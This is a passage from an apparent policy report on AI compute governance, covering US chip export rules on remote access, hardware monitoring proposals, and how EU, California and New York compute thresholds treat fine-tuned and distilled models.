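A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.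 An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

A company with access to 758 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months. It could finish the reinforcement-learning run in the earlier example, which needs 9,500 H100-hours, in about 13 hours. The rule therefore seriously hinders a Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model in a few months, but not one that wants to adapt an existing model.

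Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes features that could make the rule weaker or stronger than it looks. BIS will decide applications case by case and hasn't explained what it will consider. Data centres that already provide this much computing to restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence, and it is unclear what happens if they don't get one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. But exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is a US-headquartered company and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

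The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to such services. A company fighting the rule could argue that BIS needed the bill because it lacked that authority. The House of Representatives has passed a remote-access bill, but the Senate has not.

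### Reporting clusters and checking customers

The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters that had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Running at 40% of full speed, a cluster of this size takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's general threshold for training runs. The requirement therefore applied only to the very largest developers, and it ended with the order.

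Other governments may introduce their own chip controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. US senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

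Electricity use reveals a large cluster even if its owner doesn't report it. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Scaled down from Sastry and colleagues' figure for 20,000 H100s, a cluster of 16 would draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric showers. Electricity use alone also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

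Cloud providers have better information because they already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. In one line of research, software that analysed this kind of data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

Egan and Heim have proposed, as Ansari describes it, that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The providers wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which takes about seven million H100-hours to reach, a warning at 1% would come after 70,000 H100-hours. The small fine-tuning job takes seven, so it wouldn't trigger a warning on its own. A provider also can't see what its customers do with other providers or on their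 own hardware.

The 2023 order also required US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities. The November 2026 rule brings back customer checks for a narrower purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. These checks may reveal that a customer belongs to a Chinese company, but they won't detect customers with no such connection who are training models to help with cyberattacks.

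### Controls built into the chip

A chip could in principle count its own operations, which would make it possible to monitor even a single chip. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them a weak defence against an owner who wants to cheat.

He describes two more secure designs. One would scatter thousands of small circuits across the chip, each blocking essential functions unless the owner had a valid licence. Ten thousand of them would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. The other would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This second design is easier to protect physically, but nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip down.

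Both designs are still proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. If work started now, the mechanisms would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then, if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of 400 to 6,600.

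Barnett proposes a simpler mechanism, in which next-generation chips would work only if their location had been verified. This would help expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chips were being used for.

### Where a shortage of chips still matters

Chip controls can most clearly still reach pre-training. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is nearly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s between six and seven months. The compute needed for reinforcement learning varies much more. The earlier example would take 16 H100s less than four weeks, but a developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training a leading model would need thousands of chips.

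Developers also need chips for experiments. A hundred trials, each using 1% as much compute as the final training run, would double the total.

Running a model on a large scale takes many chips too, even when a single copy needs only a few. Suppose someone wants to run a million AI agents, each carrying out its own task. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token and each agent writes 50 tokens a second, together they need

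2 × 10^11 × 50 × 10^6 = 10^19 operations per second.

Running a million agents would take at least 25,000 H100s working at 40% of full speed. A chip shortage could therefore restrain a company that wanted that many agents to do its research, but not someone who needed only one copy of a model.

### Have export controls held back Chinese developers?

Chip controls have probably limited China's access to AI computing, but it is hard to say by how much. Some of the evidence comes from the rental market. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. This suggests that Chinese companies can't get all the chips they want at home. It also means that they had a large, legal way around the controls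 until November.

Chinese models trailed leading US models by about four to eight months in the 2026 tests described earlier. A shortage of chips could explain this gap, but so could differences in money, data and research experience, and nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without chip controls.

By contrast, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls hinder and delay competitors, but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI now that open-weight models spread innovation around the world. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derived models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

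Those figures show how widely people use Chinese models, but not whether the models would have been better, or arrived sooner, with more chips. They also show a limit of export controls, since people can adapt a published Chinese model no matter how hard it was to train.

It is unclear how many restricted chips Chinese developers already have. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim remains unverified. The Commerce Department has also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over possible export violations. If many restricted chips did reach Chinese developers, the success of their models would be evidence of poor enforcement, and we could learn little from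 it about what well-enforced controls could achieve.

### The case for stopping dangerous models before training

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, as Barnett does, and all of them want much stronger controls than any government has adopted. They think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify stopping development until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

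Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, sets four main limits:

- It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It prohibits further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.
- It requires approval and monitoring for any training above 10^22 FLOP.
- It allows more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities.

The first limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would have ruled out both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Besides the proposal by Scher and colleagues, three would ban training at a stated amount of total compute, either 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Only Scher and colleagues give a figure for training after pre-training.

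Even these limits don't cover most low-compute adaptation. The small fine-tuning job uses about a thousandth of the compute that requires approval. Training a 32-billion-weight model on 800,000 examples, as in the earlier estimate, takes about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP and wouldn't need approval. The reinforcement-learning example would need approval because it takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The agreement deals with adaptation by trying to stop anyone from training a model that could become catastrophic after a little more work. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if somebody could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, or to help build another model that would. He wants to prevent the training because these models are much harder to control afterwards, when a few chips can run a copy.

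The other difficulty is that model weights are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Normal training produces many copies on different machines, and a government has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

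This is a coherent answer to the problem of cheap adaptation, but it works only if governments act before the first such model exists, and they would have to set the limit without knowing which models could become dangerous. Barnett accepts that nobody can currently identify the point of no return and sees this as a reason to act early.

### What could undermine the limits

Scher and colleagues concede that limits on compute won't last if algorithms keep improving. If algorithms improve threefold each year, which is the low estimate, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks by two-thirds each year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. Eventually the limit would have to cover ordinary computers, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

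Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' normal progress. They particularly worry about an invention that makes much better use of fine-tuning or of compute spent running a model, because it might come with little warning. For these reasons, the agreement would restrict research as well as chips. Barnett expects any pause longer than a few months to need such restrictions.

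Another threat is distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated whether developers could train very large models this way while keeping each site too small to attract monitoring. It concluded that recent advances make this feasible enough that regulators can't rely on spotting large clusters. It recommended measures including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts and limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Nobody has shown that a developer could hide such a project in practice.

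### Objections to the restrictive approach

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They try to limit the harm by letting people keep running existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But this depends on reliable monitoring of chips. Barnett says that if governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm they were off, which would also end the use of existing models.

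The agreement would also be highly intrusive. Inspectors would need access to data centres, possibly including military ones, and governments would track AI researchers and interview them about their work. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or unlikely.

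Restricting research is the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues call it "normally a bad idea" and hope to confine it to work on more capable general models. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that work. The boundary would be hard to draw because a method that makes training cheaper helps a university building a medical model as well as a company building a general one. They also say their draft definition of AI needs refining so that it clearly excludes things like spellcheckers. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

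Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for the full agreement. Barnett's more modest immediate recommendations are that governments locate existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would also make export controls easier to enforce, so a government could support them without accepting the case for a halt.

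## Do legal definitions cover models derived from other models?

Legal definitions mostly don't cover models derived from other models. The EU, California and New York all count fine-tuning towards a model's training compute, but a company that adapts someone else's model has legal duties only if it uses far more compute than cheap adaptation needs. The strictest duties usually don't apply to a small model distilled from a leading one, because the compute used to train the leading model doesn't count towards the small model's total.

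### What counts as training compute in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The figure is only indicative. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training took less compute, and a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

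The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

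To check whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider adds up its "cumulative" compute. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If a model is built from existing weights, the compute that produced them counts too. The provider can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, reward models and publicly available synthetic data. It can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

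Fine-tuned and distilled models therefore start from very different compute totals. A fine-tuned copy of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP starts at 10^25, while a distilled model trained from scratch starts at zero and adds only the compute used to train it and to run its teacher. The compute used to run the teacher doesn't count if the teacher's answers are public. The Commission says it excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

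### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after somebody else has changed it, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the guidelines, an original provider's own later changes belong to the same model, and the provider stays responsible for them. Anyone else who alters the model is a "downstream modifier". A modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant difference is

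C_mod > C_orig / 3,

where C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig is the training compute of the original model. A modifier who doesn't know C_orig and can't estimate it uses a fallback value, which is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, it isn't obvious which company counts as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor, which suggests that the modifier is the company hosting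 the model.

The threshold is relative because training on a given set of data takes more compute on a larger model. With a fixed threshold, companies that modify small models could escape the rule more easily. But a relative threshold lets companies use a lot of compute to modify the largest models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed and price, a company could spend more than $60 million modifying such a model without becoming its provider. If the company couldn't estimate the original compute, its limit would be a tenth as high.

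The first proposal was much stricter. The consultation paper suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes the matching proposal for modifiers, a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on 800,000 examples takes an estimated 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would have exceeded the modifier threshold. Under the final rule, if the original model was trained with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same job falls below the threshold by a factor of about 130.

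### Why the Commission leaves most fine-tuners out

The European Commission wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without the duties of a model provider. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold for those duties as deliberately high, so that most fine-tuning and minor changes fall below it. The guidelines compare this with EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

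There are also far too many fine-tuned models for a regulator to monitor. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that may be above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone at the end of 2024.

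The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". Even large-scale reinforcement learning can stay below it. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero is estimated to have used a fifth as much compute as pre-training V3, so another company could have done it on V3's published weights without crossing the threshold.

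The Commission also argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should allow for them in its risk assessment, much as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. But the AI Act requires such assessments only for models with systemic risk. DeepSeek's updated R1 is below the 10^25 threshold, so unless the Commission designates it anyway, neither DeepSeek nor somebody who cheaply fine-tunes it has to assess the systemic risk of the altered version.

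The Commission chose one third because it expects a modification of this size to make a significant difference, but the guidelines give no experimental evidence for the figure. Davidson and colleagues found large gains on some tasks from fine-tuning with less than 1% of the original compute. Since one third is only an indicator, the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. For now, they set out how the Commission intends to use its enforcement powers. Since August 2026, these have included fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

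### California's definition of a developer

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is therefore likely to be a frontier model too.

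The duties, however, fall on the "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. Somebody who spends $20 fine-tuning another firm's frontier model has used far less. On the most natural reading, that person isn't a frontier developer, no matter how dangerous the altered model is.

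The state could argue the opposite, that a fine-tuner's total includes the original developer's compute, because the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run. But this reading would make every hobbyist who fine-tuned an open frontier model a frontier developer, and it would leave the words about what the person "has used" with little purpose. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading.

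Under SB 53, the original developer of a frontier model may still have to consider foreseeable modifications by others when it assesses catastrophic risk, if it publishes the model's weights. The law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that deployment will materially contribute, through certain kinds of incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for such assessments.

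### The distillation clause that New York removed

New York briefly had a rule specifically for distilled models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million.

The clause was narrower than it sounds. The New York State Senate's bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A smaller model that copied only the larger one's skill in virology might not have qualified. The bill also placed its duties on "large developers", a category limited to those that had spent more than $100 million on compute, so the clause would mainly have covered smaller models that leading developers made from their own larger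 ones. A start-up that spent $6 million copying another company's model wouldn't have been a large developer.

The 2026 amendment removed the clause. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* follows California's, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same provision for later fine-tuning, and doesn't mention distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test.

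It isn't clear whether anyone objected to the distillation clause itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Adopting California's definitions dealt with that complaint and made it easier for companies to comply in both states.

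### Earlier attempts and a federal proposal

Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. It required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions, which the department hadn't yet done when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was more explicit. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of them created a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning with less compute generally produced a "covered model derivative". But Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was covered, so a developer could have avoided the rule by starting from a model just below the threshold.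 SB 53 closes this gap for developers who fine-tune their own models.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording could have included a cheap distilled model, but legislators replaced it before passing the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep most of California's approach. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward it, but its definitions don't mention distillation. The basic publication duties would apply to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, which would exclude nearly everyone who adapts models cheaply. The text dates from 22 July 2026, when Obernolte was introducing the bill, and still has blanks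 for the bill number and committee.

The bill's definition of "substantial modification" takes a more promising approach to derived models. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The examples include releasing the weights and offering a new way to fine-tune the model. This puts the duty to assess risk on a company that regulators already know, at the point when other people become able to change its model.

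The bill is weaker on keeping the threshold up to date. More efficient algorithms and hardware are a reason to lower the threshold. The Commerce Department would have to take them into account, but could only raise the threshold.

### Three derived models under the rules

The table gives the likely result for three kinds of derived model, using New York's rules from January 2027.

| Case | EU | California and New York |
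|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP model with 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP | the fine-tuner has no provider duties | not a frontier model |
| Several companies in turn each add 30% | possibly no new provider, even above 10^25 | probably no frontier developer, even above 10^26 |
| A small model distilled from a frontier model | usually ordinary general-purpose duties at most | not a frontier model |

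**A small fine-tuning run** would not make the fine-tuner a provider. The threshold is one third of the base model's 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the compute used in the run. To reach it, the fine-tuner would have to train on 5 trillion tokens instead of 50 million and spend about $2 million instead of $20. Even the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is 3,500 times the run's compute. The result would be the same if all 50 million tokens were about making weapons. In California and New York, the threshold is 34 times the compute used to train the base model itself.

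**Several modifiers.** Suppose that a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that three unrelated companies modify it in turn. Each uses 30% as much compute as had already gone into the model it received. The total is then

5 × 10^24 × 1.3^3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines contain no rule for adding together modifications by separate companies, and each company stayed below one third of the model it received. The result depends on what "original model" means. If it means the very first model, the second company's share is 39% and that company becomes a provider, as does the third. But if four companies each added 30% of the first model's compute, they would all stay below one third on either interpretation and still reach 1.1 × 10^25.

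A single modifier could do the same with a model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding just under one third of the original training compute would take the model past 10^25 FLOP without making the modifier a provider. The original provider would have to count the same work. The guidelines treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own, so a provider couldn't avoid the rule by hiring a contractor.

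If the same chain started from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would produce a frontier model under California and New York law, though no modifier would have used more than about 2.5 × 10^25. If only the operations each person used count, then nobody in the chain, including the original developer, is a frontier developer. This gap is useful mainly to wealthy companies, since even the first modification would cost about $30 million.

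Suppose a distilled "student" model with 8 billion weights is trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, all written by a frontier model with 200 billion weights. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12), or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which probably makes the student a general-purpose model in the EU. Generating the text takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the text is private, both amounts count, and the cumulative total is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below 10^25.

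If the teacher generated ten versions of each text and the developer kept only one, generating the text would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the student would be presumed to pose systemic risk. If all the text were publicly accessible, the student's total would fall back to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With a closed teacher, the student's developer would also have to guess how many weights the teacher has.

The result is less clear if the teacher's own provider makes the student. The guidelines mention distillation as one way of developing a model and treat a provider's work after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. The duties that apply to the teacher could then cover the student too, even though the teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total.

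The student's training compute is about 1/700 of the threshold in California and New York, and neither law counts training the teacher or generating the text toward that threshold. New York's original clause probably wouldn't have covered this student either. Renting chips to train it would cost about $300,000, and generating the text once would bring the total to around $3 million, below the clause's $5 million minimum.

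### Could lawmakers close the gaps?

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four general ways to get more ability from a model than its compute count suggests. Besides fine-tuning, a developer can reuse an existing model, for instance through distillation. It can add new weights to a trained model, which is called expansion. Or it can spend more compute on each answer. They propose an adjustment for each:

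| Route | Estimated effect | Proposed adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | a detectable gain at about 15% of the original compute | count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% |
| Reuse | up to about 10 times less training compute | lower the threshold tenfold, or cover every model whose teacher exceeds it |
| Expansion | 20–76% less training compute | lower the threshold by half or more |
| More compute per answer | 100–1,000 times more per answer can replace about 100 times more training | add the equivalent training compute to the total |

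The 15% figure comes from a scaling law published with DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022. Pistillo and Villalobos take the loss to be proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Measured losses varied by about 1%, so they looked for a fall of 2%, the smallest that they could be 95% confident was real. The compute needed is

C′ / C = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

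This is weak evidence for a legal threshold. The formula describes longer training on general text, while fine-tuning uses selected data and can change some abilities much more than it changes the average loss. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved results with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute. The calculation also assumes that enough training could remove all of the loss, although some text is unpredictable. If training could remove only a quarter of the loss, a 2% fall would take 74% more compute rather than 14.4%.

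The 15% rule is more useful for its intended purpose of separating ordinary fine-tuning from a large training run presented as fine-tuning. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 operations couldn't add another 1.4 × 10^25 and claim to be below 10^26. Large developers already keep the records needed to check this. But 15% of the compute for a model trained with 2.9 × 10^24 operations is still 45,000 times the small fine-tuning run. The EU and California already count a developer's own fine-tuning from the first operation, so the rule would weaken that part of their laws. It would be stricter only if it replaced the one-third test for modifiers. The proposed counting of fine-tuning "in the aggregate" would also require each company in a chain to know what the earlier ones had done.

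The tenfold adjustment for distilled models is harder to justify. The studies behind it compare different things, including the number of weights, training steps and total compute. In one, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute (a factor of 2.5), while another model needed 50 times less compute than its teacher, so no single adjustment fits both. Lowering the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP would also fail to cover the 8-billion-weight student if its training text were public.

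A definition that covered every model trained on a frontier model's outputs would avoid the need for a discount, but it would include far too much. The $20 s1 model could have the same legal status as Gemini, its teacher. Regulators would also need to know which models were trained on which others' outputs, and developers often keep both their training data and their models' compute secret. A developer may even train on a teacher's outputs unknowingly, because somebody else has posted them online.

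Pistillo and Villalobos thought enforcement was manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. They acknowledged that cheap techniques could greatly increase the number of developers, since a team of six made Orca. They also accepted that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure savings in compute.

An adjustment for compute used to generate answers would be the hardest to enforce. A developer can report how its service runs a model, but anyone who downloads the weights can generate a thousand answers instead of one. The model would then cross a legal threshold because of how somebody used it, even though its weights had not changed.

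## Should compute remain the trigger for regulation?

Training compute is still the most practical way to decide which large new models regulators should examine first. It is a poor way to find dangerous models that people make cheaply from existing ones, but a rule based on a model's abilities, its developer's size or a regulator's judgement would also miss most adapted models.

### Compute as a first filter

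No single measure is both easy to check and closely related to risk. Tests of what a model can do reveal more about risk than training compute does, but they are expensive and come later. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using training compute only to determine which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer could drop early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

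Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide what to assess more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, although the number of users doesn't measure how harmful a platform is.

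A compute filter also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, more than most start-ups or university groups could spend on one model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require tests of every new model. That would mean thousands of tests on models very unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would be least able to afford the testing. Regulators could count a model's users instead, but only after its release.

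Heim and Koessler add that developers can't easily game a compute threshold, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. This argument works well for models trained from scratch but is much weaker for distilled models, which get much of their ability from compute that somebody else has already used.

### Why critics distrust compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models and so has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on her essay, questions the assumptions that more compute makes a model more capable and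 that a more capable model is more dangerous.

On the first assumption, Cohere points out that better data, new network designs and fine-tuning can all improve a model without much more compute. It gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, which outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. But these examples compare numbers of weights, not training compute. By the 6ND formula, training 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes slightly more compute than training 176 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The examples therefore show that size is a bad guide to ability, but are weaker evidence that compute is too.

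On the second assumption, Cohere compares measuring compute to judging an electrical hazard by its wattage, regardless of whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A language model that searches a historical archive can do less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. The content of the training data and any safety training also affect the risk.

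Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, describes two conflicting pressures to change them. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, so lawmakers have to raise it. But as methods improve, models below the threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Because the same money buys more compute each year, the $100 million cost test in California's vetoed SB 1047 partly dealt with the first problem but made the second worse.

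Both sides accept that compute thresholds need to be supplemented with other measures. Heim and Koessler also accept that compute is a crude proxy and that regulators will have to update the thresholds, and Cohere accepts that thresholds have some merit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

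Heim and Koessler still disagree with Cohere about how much it matters when a compute threshold misses a dangerous model. They think other rules can deal with many risks from low-compute models, while Cohere worries that thresholds will draw attention away from harms that smaller models already cause. Cheap adaptation partly supports Cohere's position, because it increases the number of capable models that a threshold misses. But it isn't a reason for regulators to give less attention to the largest models, which are still the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

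### Inference compute weakens the filter

A model's ability depends partly on how much computation the user spends running it. For example, the 32-billion-weight model from earlier could write 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each to a single question using

2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

At 40% of full speed, one H100 would take about 27 minutes, which costs less than $2. The extra attempts may make the model much more useful if the user can recognise a correct answer, but they don't add to its training compute.

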